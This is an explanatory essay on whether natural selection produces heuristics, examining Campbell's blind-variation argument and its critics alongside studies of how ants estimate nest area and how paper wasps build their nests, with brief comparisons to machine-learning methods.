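# Evolution as a search process that produces heuristics, and the analogy to machine learning

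## The question and the terms it needs

Many animals act on heuristics, which are rules that take little effort to apply and usually give a good enough result, but fail in predictable kinds of case. Biologists trace many of these rules to natural selection, the process by which inherited differences spread or die out depending on how well their carriers reproduce. For example, scouts of *Leptothorax albipennis*, a small ant that nests in cracks in rock, judge the size of a possible nest by how often they cross a scent trail they laid there on an earlier visit. Mallon and Franks (2000), in *Ants estimate area using Buffon's needle*, matched this method to a piece of geometry that the Comte de Buffon proposed in the eighteenth century. Nobody taught the ants this rule or designed it for them, so how did it arise?

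The puzzle combines three separate questions. The first is whether natural selection produces heuristics or only behaviour that looks rule-governed to an observer. Biologists can answer this by studying animals, at least case by case.

Is producing a heuristic the same as discovering it? In *Embodied Heuristics*, the psychologist Gigerenzer (2021) writes that Buffon found the method "millennia after the ants did", and describes evolution as "millions of years of learning". Some philosophers go further and treat evolution itself as a cognitive process, a position that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* describes. All this language may be loose, because people who discover something ordinarily have some understanding of what they have found, and it is not obvious that anything in the history of the ants had that.

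A further question is what follows for artificial systems. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, gets its abilities from training, so it may contain learned heuristics, meaning heuristics that a system has because of its own training or search and that nobody wrote into it. Answering yes to one question does not settle the next. Selection could produce many heuristics without discovering any of them, and a network could contain many heuristics even if its training had little in common with evolution.

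### Natural selection and fitness

Charles Darwin illustrated natural selection with wolves. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey, starve less often and leave more cubs. The cubs inherit the long legs, and over many generations long legs become common. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced the process to three principles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out: individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble others, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. Biologists use "natural selection" for this whole cycle and sometimes for its sorting step alone. "Selective retention" is a clearer name for the sorting step, which keeps the variants that did better so that later variation starts from them.

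Retention requires inheritance as well as success, and both must occur in the same parents. The philosopher Samir Okasha points out that a trait can help its bearers on average, and run in families on average, and still not spread. This happens if the parents with many offspring are not the ones whose offspring resemble them.

When offspring always follow their parents' rule, a rule with fitness w that is followed by a share p of the population will have a share of p × w / W in the next generation, where W is the population's average fitness. If one ant colony in a hundred has scouts with a better measuring rule, and these colonies leave 10% more daughter colonies than the rest, the rule reaches half the population after about 48 generations and 99% after about 48 more.

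Fitness in that formula means the expected number of offspring, or copies, that a variant leaves. If it meant the number an organism actually had, "the fitter leave more offspring" would be true by definition and would explain nothing, which is an old complaint against Darwin's theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, the common reply among philosophers is that fitness is a probabilistic tendency, much as fragility is a tendency to break. A colony with excellent scouts may still die in a flood, just as a fragile cup may never break. A plain average is only an approximation, though. A lineage that has two offspring every year and one that alternates between one and three both average two, yet over any two years the first grows fourfold and the second threefold. No one has found an undisputed formula that covers every such complication, but the average is good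 enough for comparing simple rules.

It also shows how a fallible rule can spread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* gives a model with two states of the world and two possible responses. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose a predator is near on one occasion in ten. Feeding gives an animal 1 unit of fitness when it is safe and 0 when the predator is near, while hiding gives 0.8 either way. An animal that always feeds averages 0.9, and one that always hides averages 0.8. A third animal hides when it hears a rustle and feeds otherwise. If it hears a rustle 80% of the time when the predator is near and 20% of the time when it is not, it averages about 0.93, so its rule spreads.

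In general, listening for the rustle beats constant feeding when the ratio of the correct-alarm rate to the false-alarm rate is greater than the ratio of the loss from a false alarm to the saving from a correct one, each weighted by how common its situation is. Here the first ratio is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4, and the second is (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.8), or 2.25. If every right response instead had a payoff of 1 and every wrong one 0, the same animal would do worse than one that never listens, with an average payoff of 0.8 compared with 0.9. Accuracy alone therefore does not decide whether a rule spreads. The calculation also leaves out the resources needed to grow and run the ears.

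### What "blind" means

Biologists call mutation random, but mutations are not all equally likely. Some sites in a genome mutate at least ten times as often as others. Cytosine, one of the four chemical letters of DNA, is unstable, so stretches rich in it change more often. Ultraviolet light tends to alter stretches where another letter, thymine, repeats. The philosopher Merlin recounts in *Evolutionary Chance Mutation* (2010) that geneticists knew mutation rates were unequal before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

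"Blind" has a narrower meaning. Variation is blind when a variant's chance of arising does not depend on whether it would help. *Is mutation nonrandom?* (2022), a post on the evolution blog The Panda's Thumb, uses temperature as an example. If mutation were not blind, a warming climate would bring a larger share of mutations that help an organism bear heat, and a cooling climate a smaller share. The biologist who wrote the post knew of no evidence for such shifts.

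As a statement about statistics, though, the definition is slightly too strong. Stress can raise mutation rates in bacteria, so useful mutations, along with many useless ones, occur more often when the bacteria need them. The hardest case that Merlin discusses involves a strain of *E. coli* that cannot make the nutrient leucine because one of its genes is broken. When Barbara Wright and colleagues starved the strain of leucine, the mutation rate rose in the stretch of DNA that holds the broken gene, and the mutation that repairs the gene became more likely too. Eva Jablonka and Marion Lamb concluded that such mutations are not random, since they occur when and where the organism needs them.

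Merlin disagrees because the chemistry does not favour mutations that repair a gene over those that damage it further at the same spot. Starvation switches on the genes for making leucine, and their DNA partly unwinds while in use, which exposes single strands that mutate easily. Merlin therefore calls a mutation "directed" only if it is more likely where it helps than where it does not, and also clearly more likely than the harmful and neutral mutations that could occur in the same conditions. She argues that no known mutation passes both tests. This seems right, and the short definition still holds if "does not depend on" means that a mutation's usefulness plays no part in causing it.

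### Search as generate and test

Search means generating candidates from a space of possibilities and using a test to decide which to keep. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, made it the core of problem solving in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976). On their account, a person has a problem when they can test for a solution but can't immediately produce one. In chess, the standard example, any beginner can recognise checkmate and list the legal moves, but nobody has a procedure that lists only winning moves.

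A search can rarely try every candidate, so it matters how the candidates arise. Hélie and Pizlo point out in *When is psychology research useful in artificial intelligence?* that a salesperson who must visit 82 cities has more than 10^120 routes to choose from. Newell and Simon used algebra to illustrate two ways of generating candidates. To solve 5X + 3 = 2X + 12, one could try random numbers and check each in the equation, or one could subtract 2X and then 3 from both sides and divide by 3 to get X = 3 without a wrong guess. Guessing at random is blind variation, while the algebraic method is guided variation, which is variation already narrowed by something learned or evolved earlier, in this case the knowledge of which changes leave the solution intact.

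Guidance helps a search only if the space has some order. Newell and Simon observed that if solutions were scattered at random, no search method could do better than chance. Similarly, building on earlier successes helps only if the neighbours of a good candidate tend to be better than candidates picked at random. There is some reason to expect this in biology, because the statistician Ronald Fisher showed mathematically that a small genetic change is more likely to be beneficial than a large one.

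Natural selection fits the description of search fairly well. Mutation and the reshuffling of genes generate the candidates, the possible genomes make up the space, and reproduction is the test. The test fits less well than the rest. Newell and Simon's problem solver has its test before the search begins, whereas nobody sets a species a problem, and what counts as success changes as rivals and predators evolve. This complicates any claim that the outcome is a discovery.

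### The word "heuristic"

"Heuristic" comes from a Greek verb meaning to discover, which is awkward here because discovery is one of the things in dispute. The mathematician George Pólya gave the word its modern use in 1945, and *On the history of heuristic* (2017) criticizes later writers on creative problem solving for seldom crediting him. Pólya's heuristics were advice for people stuck on a problem, such as looking for a similar one or breaking the problem into parts and recombining them. The ant's heuristic is an end product rather than an aid to discovery, so the word's Greek root is not evidence of where it came from.

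Herbert Simon carried the idea into psychology and economics. In his account, a person choosing a house sets a standard and takes the first house that meets it, rather than comparing every house on the market. People do this partly because their brainpower is limited. Simon also thought that the task itself often makes the best answer impossible to find, as Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) explain in *Homo Heuristicus*. For example, chess has an optimal line of play, but no computer or mind can find it.

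From the 1970s, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky damaged the reputation of heuristics by showing that people judge probabilities using shortcuts, such as how easily an example comes to mind, that lead to systematic errors. Gigerenzer's group replied in the 1990s that a heuristic is good or bad only relative to an environment. *The rationality wars* (Gigerenzer, 2024) recounts the dispute, but Gigerenzer calls himself a combatant in it, so his history is unlikely to be neutral.

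Some data support his side. *Heuristics, History of* (Hertwig and Pachur, 2015) describes a comparison across 19 data sets, with tasks such as guessing which of two cities has the higher rate of homelessness. Konstantinos Katsikopoulos and colleagues tuned each method on one part of the data, the training set, and scored it on the rest, the test set. The score measured generalisation, which is success on cases other than those used to select or train a rule. With three to ten training examples, a heuristic that uses only the most reliable clue that distinguishes the two options did better than standard statistical methods that weigh all the clues. Because the result concerns scarce data, it gives no reason to think that simple rules do better when data are plentiful.

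The definition at the start of this section draws on both camps, because a heuristic that suits one environment will fail in others, often predictably. Behavioural biologists use "rule of thumb" to mean a simple heuristic that an animal follows, and Mallon and Franks apply the term to the ant's method.

### Gradient descent, reinforcement learning and evolutionary algorithms

Gradient descent is the usual way to train a neural network. The network is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, and large language models have billions of them. Training is meant to lower the loss, a number that measures the model's error. For each parameter, the computer works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For example, suppose a model with one parameter,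 w, predicts 2w where the right answer is 6, and the loss is the squared error. At w = 1 the loss is 16 and its slope is −16, so increasing w lowers the loss. Subtracting 0.05 times the slope from w moves it to 1.8, where the loss is 5.76. After many such steps, w settles close to 3.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome. Training makes actions that led to high reward more likely in similar situations. A chess program might receive 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, without being told which of its moves were good. It has to vary its play because it gets no information about moves it never makes. When the program is a neural network, training usually adjusts it by gradient descent, so a single training run can involve both methods.

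An evolutionary algorithm is a computer search that mutates candidates, scores them and builds on the best. For the salesperson with 82 cities, it might start from a hundred random routes, swap a few cities in each, keep the shortest routes and repeat. Programmers call the score "fitness", by analogy with biology, but they choose what it measures. The method needs no slope, so it is useful for things like routes or program code, which can't be increased by a tiny amount.

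### Evolved mechanisms and evolving ideas

The term "evolutionary epistemology", which the psychologist Donald Campbell coined in 1974, covers two easily confused claims that apply Darwin's theory to knowledge. The philosopher Michael Bradie distinguished them in 1986. One is that evolution built the mechanisms with which animals and people think, such as senses and brains. The other is that ideas themselves evolve. Karl Popper held a version of the second claim, in which scientists put forward conjectures and criticism eliminates the bad ones.

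The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the claim that selection shaped the brain and the claim that theories evolve by selection do not support each other. Selection may have shaped the brain even if science advances by deliberate reasoning that is nothing like selection. Theories might also compete and die out like species even if the brains that hold them owe their abilities to something other than selection for thinking well. Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. Evidence about the brain's mechanisms can be hard to get, because brains leave few fossils and it is often unclear what a given structure evolved to do.

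The question of who worked out the ant's rule is about mechanisms, and the evolution of scientific theories is relevant to it only as a comparison. Trained networks are harder to classify. Biologists distinguish the development of an individual from the development of a lineage, and a network is trained within the history of one individual system. On that view, a learned heuristic is more like something an ant learns in its lifetime than something it inherits, unless training plays the same role for the network that many generations of selection played for the ant.

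## The philosophical argument that blind variation produces heuristics

Donald Campbell argued that every shortcut by which a creature copes with the world, from an inherited reflex to a scientist's hunch, goes back to trials that nobody could have picked out in advance as the right ones. He published the argument in 1960, in an article on creative thought, and developed it in 1974. His last paper, which Evolution and Cognition (1997) printed after his death, repeats the core of it and revises one part. The argument has six steps:

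1. A creature gains knowledge when it comes to fit its surroundings better than its existing knowledge would have allowed. Working out the consequences of what it already knew does not count.
2. If the creature had known beforehand that a new response would work, it would already have had the knowledge. Its first trial of the response must therefore go beyond what it could foresee, and in that sense be blind.
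3. Trials that succeed and trials that fail therefore start out alike, and the environment makes the difference between them.
4. A gain lasts only if something preserves it. The process needs a source of variation, a consistent test, and a way of keeping whatever passes.
5. The results can then replace costly trials. An animal with eyes does not have to walk into a wall to find out that it is there. Such shortcuts narrow later search, but the knowledge in them came from earlier blind trials.
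6. The shortcuts also involve blind trials of their own, of a cheaper kind.

The first two steps resemble the puzzle in Plato's *Meno* about how anyone can look for what they do not know, and they are nearly true by definition. Heuristics come in at step 5, because a shortcut that worked in the past takes little effort to use but may fail in new conditions. Step 6 is a claim about how eyes and minds work, so it could be false even if the other five are right.

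In 1960 Campbell counted any stored program that adapts an organism to its environment as knowledge, which would include a measuring rule that an ant inherits. By 1995 he thought this usage needlessly hindered discussion with philosophers, and he reserved the word for processes that substitute for life-and-death selection, with vision as the main example. Under the later usage, an inherited rule is not itself knowledge, though using it to measure a nest presumably produces some. This change in terminology does not affect his account of how the rule originated.

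### Tests that stand in for other tests

Selection by death is slow and kills many organisms. Campbell used the term "vicarious selector" for a faster, less harmful test inside the organism that partly replaces this selection. Pain is an example, because it stops an animal from doing things that would often have injured or killed its ancestors. He arranged the processes that use such tests in a hierarchy of eleven levels, which Cziko's *Without Miracles* (1995) explains with examples.

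The lowest level is genetic adaptation, and the next is problem solving without memory. The bacterium *E. coli* can swim in a fairly straight line or tumble until it points in a random new direction. It keeps swimming if it senses that it is getting closer to food, and otherwise it tumbles again. The tumbles are the blind variation, and its sensors do the selecting. Without the sensors, the only test of a direction would be whether the bacterium starved. This rule is a simple heuristic. Its predictable weakness is that it can lead the bacterium to a small source of food when there is a richer one elsewhere. The bacterium also keeps no record of the directions it has tried, so it may choose a bad one twice.

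Thought is several levels higher. Suppose someone wants to fit a piano into their living room. They imagine the sofa under the window, notice that the piano would then block the bookcase, and try another arrangement in their head. The imagined arrangements are the variation, and the person's view of the room is the selector, which saves them from moving the furniture to test each one. Campbell put thinking about a room one can see on the sixth level and thinking about it from memory, say in a piano shop, on the seventh.

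The hierarchy is nested because each selector was once a variant that some other selector kept. The person relies on their memory of the room because memory has served them well, and they have eyes because ancestors with poor eyesight left fewer offspring. *The Organization of Knowledge* (2022) objects that this history is incomplete because Campbell never explains what makes an inner process stand in for something in the world. It argues that an explanation would have to describe how the process regulates the organism's behaviour and internal state.

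Campbell's claim that shortcuts themselves search blindly is hardest to accept for vision. Cziko defends it with the example of a blind man who has to find his way out of an unfamiliar house. At first he feels along the walls. A cane makes the same search safer, and a device that turns distance into musical pitch lets him search without moving. A hostage who has just removed his blindfold is in much the same position, since he too has to look around before he finds the door.

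A hostage looking for the door of a room will not look for it on the ceiling. Cziko agrees that such constraints help, but argues that a constraint that fits the problem must itself have come from somewhere, and that it doesn't show which of the remaining places has the door. He adds that it may stop working, as it would for a hostage in a cellar whose only exit is a hatch overhead.

### The Logic Theorist

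Herbert Simon's work looked like a counterexample. He, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw had written the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in symbolic logic. It was part of the background to the theory in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958). The program used heuristics instead of trying steps at random. One heuristic kept any step that made a formula more similar to the one the program was trying to prove, and dropped any step that made it less similar.

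Campbell accepted that this worked. He called such heuristics "partial truths" and said that they applied knowledge someone had already gained. They save much search, but they rule out any proof that has to move away from its goal before reaching it. Similarly, a walker who only takes steps that bring them closer to a shop across the river will never go back to the bridge behind them. The program had not learned the similarity rule. Its programmers wrote it in, so for Campbell the rule explained why the search was short but not how it found anything new.

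Readers disagree about whether Campbell thought the guided search itself was blind. Bruce Nielson holds that for Campbell any search counts as blind if its heuristics might be wrong, even when a computer follows them mechanically. *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* (2020), a blog post replying to Nielson, argues that only the search within the narrowed space is blind. Campbell's next sentence supports the post's reading, because it contrasts applying what is already known with new discoveries, which require "a blind generation of alternatives".

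We can separate the two parts with one of Cziko's examples, in which a thief has a stolen bank card but doesn't know its four-digit code. If the machine allows unlimited attempts, the thief can try all 10,000 codes in order and will need about 5,000 tries on average. This search is orderly but still blind, because the order has nothing to do with which code is right. If the thief believes that people use their birthdays, only 366 combinations of day and month remain, and if that belief is true of this card, the thief will need about 180 tries on average. The belief is a partial truth that guides the search to those 366 codes, but the thief is still blind about which of them is right. On Nielson's reading, the whole search would be blind simply because the belief might be false. Almost every search by a fallible creature would then be blind, so calling a search blind would barely distinguish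 it from others.

### Stein and Lipton's defence

Human guesses often seem too good to be blind. *Where Guesses Come From* (Stein and Lipton, 1989) considers the objection that ideas therefore do not evolve the way species do. Which mutations occur does not depend on the problems an organism faces, but scientists' problems plainly influence the hypotheses they think of. An astronomer's new conjecture, for example, is nearly always about astronomy.

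They reply in part that some of the randomness in thought is hidden. They illustrate this with a swindle described by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A con man writes to 1,024 gamblers about next week's match, telling half of them that team A will win and the other half that it will lose. He drops the 512 who received the wrong prediction, divides the rest in two and repeats the trick. After ten rounds, one gambler has seen ten correct predictions in a row and may pay a lot for the next. The con man has sent 2,046 letters, half of them wrong, and knows nothing about sport. The gambler thinks he does because all the wrong predictions went to other people.

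We see the organisms that survived and few of the failed mutants, and a scientist's failures can disappear too. She may have tried many ideas unconsciously, or considered them and forgotten, or hit on a theory by luck and made up a justification later. Stein and Lipton offer these as possibilities but do not show how common they are. The testimony Cziko collects is not much help either. The mathematician Henri Poincaré, for example, described a sleepless night after black coffee when he felt ideas collide until pairs locked together. But he also believed that most combinations never reach consciousness. If so, he could not have observed how they arose.

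A rule that has passed many tests is useful as a heuristic only if later cases resemble the earlier ones. The swindle lacks this resemblance. The con man's first ten predictions have no bearing on the next match, so his eleventh is as likely to be wrong as right.

Stein and Lipton admit that hidden randomness is not enough. They say it would be wild to suppose that Kepler reached his laws of planetary motion in a single random jump. Biologists face a similar problem with wings, which no single mutation could produce. They solve it with preadaptation, in which a structure that evolved for one use becomes the starting point for another without any foresight. A half-wing is useless for flying, but it may have helped its owner trap insects.

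Stein and Lipton argue that heuristics play the role in thought that preadaptations play in evolution. A chemist who wants to know why a compound behaves oddly starts from explanations that worked for similar compounds. Scientists also prefer hypotheses they can test, and they tend to change an old theory as little as they can while still fitting the data. Many copy what the historian Thomas Kuhn called exemplars, model solutions that show what a good answer in their field looks like. All of these restrict the guesses a scientist makes, and Stein and Lipton call anything that does so a heuristic, which is a much wider meaning than a low-effort rule that usually works.

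Heuristics also need an origin. Someone who has lost their keys may look first in their coat pocket because lost things tend to turn up where the person often leaves them. That belief rests on the expectation that the future will resemble the past. Each heuristic rests on a more general one, but the series has to stop somewhere. According to Stein and Lipton, it stops either at a blind guess that worked or at a heuristic the person was born with.

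*Variations in Variation and Selection*, which Mark Bickhard finished after Campbell's death, generalizes the point. Bickhard and Campbell (2003) ask how a process could meet a requirement without selection for meeting it. It could do so by luck or because something guided it, but the guidance would itself fit the requirement either by luck or because of earlier selection. Luck may explain a single success but explains regular success poorly, so selection is the only good explanation left.

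Stein and Lipton reject the idea that innate heuristics are blind just because blind mutation and natural selection produced them, since this would make the theory trivial. They imagine creatures whose beliefs are all innate. Such creatures never guess at anything, yet by this reasoning their thought would count as blind because their genes evolved blindly. The theory would then amount to the claim that Darwin was right about biology. Stein and Lipton therefore leave innate heuristics, which would include a rule that an ant inherits, to biologists.

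They also argue that most scientific heuristics are acquired, because many apply to a single field and change much faster than genes do. Innate rules and observations together leave open far more hypotheses than scientists consider, so something learned must narrow the choice. And if Kuhn is right that scientists find new exemplars only after giving up the old ones, the search for them must be largely unguided.

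Innate heuristics still seem to spoil the parallel with biology, because they guide thought from outside the process of guessing. Stein and Lipton reply that biological variation also has built-in restrictions, which they call "genetic heuristics". For example, the chemistry of DNA rules out some variants. Other mutations, such as one that left a mammal without a heart, kill the embryo, so they never appear in adults.

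These examples are weaker parallels than they seem. The death of an embryo is early selection rather than a limit on which mutations occur. The chemistry of DNA limits variation, but nothing in Stein and Lipton's account suggests that it makes useful mutations more common than harmful ones, whereas a chemist's experience does favour useful guesses. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat conjectured that genomes contain evolved rules that favour useful mutations. Such rules would be a much closer parallel to the chemist's experience.

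### Whether the theory could be false

Stein and Lipton also answer several earlier critics of evolutionary epistemology. Michael Ruse objected in 1986 that the appeal to preadaptation draws the parallel with biology at scientists' methods of inquiry, when it should be drawn at their discoveries. Stein and Lipton reply that one could divide genes in the same way, since some genes regulate others. Peter Skagestad thought that biological preadaptations open up possibilities while heuristics close them off. Stein and Lipton argue that preadaptations and heuristics each do both. For example, a half-wing makes a wing possible and an arm in the same place much less likely.

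Paul Thagard and David Hull raised the more serious objection that scientists, unlike genes, want to solve their problems. Stein and Lipton reply that wanting a solution either has no effect on which guesses occur or restricts them, in which case it is a heuristic. This reply is weak because, if every influence on a guess is by definition a heuristic, no evidence that guesses are guided could count against the theory.

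Cziko considers the related charge that Campbell's argument is a tautology. Campbell's statement that increasing knowledge "of necessity" means going beyond what one already has does sound like a definition, but Cziko points out that the larger claim, that all gains in fit come from blind variation and selection, could be false. Knowledge might have come from prayer, or from the mind passively absorbing regularities, as many English-speaking philosophers used to believe.

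Cziko finds some processes that improve fit without selection. A locksmith can press a blank key into a lock and use the marks to cut a key that fits, without making any wrong keys first. Cziko also counts neural networks trained by gradient descent as a case in which the environment shapes a system directly. He concludes that Campbell's claim goes too far if it means that every process that improves fit must work by selection. But Cziko thinks any process that works in another way must owe its existence to earlier selection.

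Another of Cziko's examples shows a gap in step 2 of the argument. A farmer who does not know how much fertilizer to use tries a little more, sees the yield rise, and keeps adding more until the yield drops. Cziko remarks that only the first amount involves much blind variation. The next increase still goes beyond what the farmer knows, because they cannot be certain it will help, but the last harvest makes it more likely to help than to harm. Step 2 therefore shows only that a new trial is blind in the sense that nobody knows it will succeed, not in the biologists' sense, which concerns how variants arise.

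Campbell would probably say that the farmer's advantage comes from knowledge gained in earlier trials. This is a fair reply, but he would be giving up the idea that each new success began as a blind trial in the biologists' sense, and keeping only a claim about where guidance ultimately comes from. *The Principle of Blind Variation*, a text that follows Campbell, openly treats that claim as a postulate.

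### What counts as blind in thought

*Updating Evolutionary Epistemology* (Heintz, 2018) gives another reason that scientists' ideas are not blind. In biology, the chemistry that produces a mutation has nothing to do with what makes its carrier succeed. In science, the things that lead someone to an idea often also influence whether the idea succeeds. Newton invented calculus to solve problems in mechanics, and calculus succeeded partly because it solved them. Inventors also usually start from knowledge they share with other scientists, and new ideas spread more easily when they build on that knowledge.

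Heintz also doubts step 6's requirement that minds search blindly underneath their shortcuts. He argues that a brain that worked through a huge number of useless ideas would be a liability with a predator nearby, so it is implausible that blind search evolved first and fast heuristics later. He adds that cognitive psychology has given the idea little support, and that Campbell relied too heavily on famous scientists' accounts of sudden insight.

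Gabora (2013) uses Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* to object to the selection half of the theory. She argues that each sketch changed the standard by which Picasso judged the next, so the sketches did not compete under a common standard. This seems right about the painting, but judging by a changing standard is still a kind of selection.

Heintz accepts the biological part of Campbell's theory, that blind variation and selection produced our innate abilities, but he disputes that learning and discovery work the same way. Part of the dispute is about the word "blind". Heintz reports an analysis by the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner in which a hypothesis is blind if the way it arose does nothing to justify it, so that only later tests can. Blind in this sense does not mean completely random, since people's abilities and existing knowledge limit what they can think of. An expert's hunch and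 a wild guess would be equally blind under this definition, which, as Kronfeldner remarks, explains little about how people come up with hypotheses.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, who defends Campbell's theory of creativity, proposes a definition of blindness that does describe the thinker. *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (Simonton, 2013) uses three quantities: how likely the person was to produce the idea, how useful it was, and how much they knew about its usefulness beforehand. Blindness is therefore a matter of degree. A mechanic who checks the battery of a car that won't start is hardly blind, because the idea comes readily and the mechanic knows that it often works. Someone who tries a repair they were unlikely to think of, with no idea whether it will help, is much blinder, even if it works.

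Simonton's version is more useful for studying people because it allows some successful ideas to be blinder than others. He also argues that blinder ideas are more creative. However, he defines both creativity and blindness using the same three quantities, so some of that relationship may come from his definitions rather than his observations.

### What the argument establishes

Campbell's argument convincingly explains where heuristics could come from. Blind variation and selection can produce a fallible rule that takes little effort to use, without anyone understanding why it works, as long as the environment stays similar enough for past success to predict future success. The argument also rules out treating guidance as a final explanation. If an animal or a person searches well by using a good heuristic, we still need to explain why the heuristic fits the problem.

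The argument that blind variation produces heuristics does not show that every step was blind. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The trial-and-error method* argues that the success of Darwin's theory shows that blind variation is sufficient for evolution, but not that it is necessary. Guided trials would also lead to evolution if something eliminated the bad ones and kept the good ones. Whether mutation is blind is a question for experiments.

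Selection can also spread things that fit nothing in particular. Stephen Toulmin, another evolutionary epistemologist, had modeled the evolution of knowledge on the Romance languages, which branched much as species do. Campbell objected in his last paper that Portuguese suits Portugal no better than Romanian would. So a rule being common is not enough to show that selection kept it because it worked.

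The argument also cannot establish where a particular rule came from. An ant scout might inherit its way of measuring a nest, learn it through its own trial and error, or use an ability that evolved for something else. Campbell's theory is compatible with all three, since each has selection somewhere in its history, so finding out which is true requires studying the ants.

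## Studies of animal rules of thumb

### A test for heuristics

We need a test that some evolved traits could fail before we can call the ant's way of measuring a nest a heuristic. In *Evolution and the Metabolism of Error*, the philosopher William Wimsatt lists six properties that he finds in every problem-solving heuristic he knows of. He pairs each with a property of adaptations, which are traits that natural selection has shaped for some use.

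| Property | In heuristics | In adaptations |
|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | Can give a wrong answer even when someone applies it correctly | Can fail to achieve what it is for |
| Low cost | Needs less memory, computation or other resources than the method it replaces | Works well enough, often enough, for what it costs |
| Systematic error | Fails in certain kinds of case, often in a certain direction | Fails in conditions that an experimenter can set up |
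| Substitution | Swaps the problem for an easier one that is related but not equivalent | Responds to something easy to detect instead of the thing that matters |
| Relativity to a purpose | Suits one job and may be bad for another | Often works imperfectly after taking on a new job |
| Descent | Comes from earlier heuristics, and so belongs to a family of similar ones | Resembles its counterparts in other individuals and species, with variations |

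Animals that prepare for winter when the days get shorter are a clear example of substitution. Cold threatens them, but day length is easier to detect and usually predicts cold well. An experimenter can use a lamp to break the link between the two, and the animals may then prepare at the wrong time.

Wimsatt says that heuristics and adaptations "share a common functional logic" because evolutionary processes produced both, but he does not conclude that heuristics are only adaptations. In an earlier version of the list, published in 1997 in the journal Evolution and Cognition, he suggested that adaptations are special kinds of heuristics. The later view is safer, because it is odd to call a fur coat a heuristic. Fur keeps an animal warm with modest resources, guarantees nothing and becomes a burden in a heatwave, but it doesn't substitute an easier question for a harder one. Substitution is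 probably the property that best separates rules from other useful traits. Wimsatt noted in 1997 that it is easiest to demonstrate in sensing and movement.

This is much stricter than Stein and Lipton's broad definition. A restriction on variation could meet their definition even if it never led to error, whereas Wimsatt requires a heuristic to fail in characteristic ways. Stein and Lipton also concentrate on heuristics for producing guesses, although they accept that others guide testing. The ant's rule is for testing, because it helps a scout judge a nest it has already found rather than decide where to look for one.

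### How an ant measures a nest

Mallon and Franks collected colonies of the ant *Leptothorax albipennis* near the Dorset coast of England and built them flat nests from cardboard and microscope slides. They took the roof off each colony's old nest to make it move, then recorded which new nest the whole colony settled in. In one experiment, 15 of 16 colonies chose a nest of a standard size or larger over one that was half the standard size. In another, all 15 colonies rejected a nest five-eighths of the standard size.

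The ants could therefore tell areas apart, and they might have done it in several ways. A scout could measure the length of the walls. Mallon and Franks tested this by offering colonies a standard nest and a half-size nest with walls of the same length, and 10 of 13 colonies still chose the standard nest. A scout could also go by how far it walks, on average, before it bumps into a wall. A cardboard barrier down the middle of a standard nest shortens these walks, but nine colonies chose a nest with a barrier and six chose one without.

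The other candidate was the rule already described, in which a scout goes by crossings of its own scent trail. If its paths on the first and second visits have lengths L₁ and L₂ and cross N times, the area A is approximately

A = 2·L₁·L₂ / (π·N).

The formula works because a trail of fixed length is spread more thinly over a larger floor. On average, each square centimetre holds L₁/A centimetres of trail. An ant that meets the trail at random angles crosses it (2/π)·L₁/A times for each centimetre it walks. Multiplying this by L₂ gives the total number of crossings, which can be rearranged to find the area. For example, two 50 cm paths with 80 crossings give an area of 2 × 50 × 50 / (π × 80), or about 20 cm². The scouts that Mallon and Franks filmed in standard nests walked a median of 73 cm on their first visit and 50 cm on their second, with roughly 350 crossings, which gives an area of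 about 6.6 cm².

An ant can judge a nest's area without doing this arithmetic. If a scout's first path is always about the same length, the rate at which it crosses that trail on its second visit is inversely proportional to the area, so it only has to reject a nest where the rate is too high. The filmed visits fit this idea, since both first and second visits most often lasted around 200 seconds.

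The crossing rate should double in a nest half the size. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005) report in *Simple heuristics and rules of thumb* that the measured rate rose by a factor of 1.96. This close match shows that crossings are a reliable sign of area, but not that the ants use them.

To judge a nest's size by how often it crosses its own trail, an ant scout must be able to recognise that trail. Several scouts may explore the same nest, and if their trails all smelled alike, a popular nest would seem small. Mallon and Franks found that scouts usually made shorter visits after the first one. But when the experimenters replaced a nest with an identical one that a nestmate had explored, the returning scout stayed as long as on a first visit. Six of the nine scouts that the researchers analysed also slowed down significantly when they crossed their own earlier path.

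The most direct test changed the number of crossings without changing the nest's area. Mallon and Franks offered colonies a standard nest and a half-size nest, each with two sheets of acetate on the floor. In the half-size nest, the upper sheet had holes over half of the floor. Fifteen minutes into the experiment, the researchers removed this sheet, and with it about half of the scent trail. If scouts relied on crossings, the half-size nest should now have seemed as large as the standard one. Eight colonies chose the half-size nest, and 12 chose the standard nest.

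Twenty colonies are too few to show that the two nests had become equally attractive. A weak preference for the larger nest could easily produce a split of 12 to 8. Still, only one colony in 16 had picked a half-size nest in the earlier experiment, so the change was large and in the direction the trail rule predicts. If scouts had instead measured the walls or the distance between them, their choices should not have changed.

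### Wasp nests and moving targets

The paper wasp *Polistes dominulus* builds its nest out of hexagonal cells, one at a time. In nests of up to 15 cells, researchers have seen only 18 arrangements. All of them are compact, which saves material and makes the nest strong. But Hutchinson and Gigerenzer explain that saving material does not predict which arrangements wasps build, because 155 arrangements would be best for that purpose and some of the 18 are less compact than they could be.

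Karsai and Pénzes found a rule that does better. In their model, the wasp adds each cell where the surrounding walls have the greatest combined age. This rule accounts for all the observed arrangements but one, which could result from a small building mistake. A wasp might judge a wall's age from a fading scent or from how developed the larva inside is. Once nests grow beyond 15 cells, other shapes appear, perhaps because the wasp no longer visits every possible site or because older walls are harder to tell apart.

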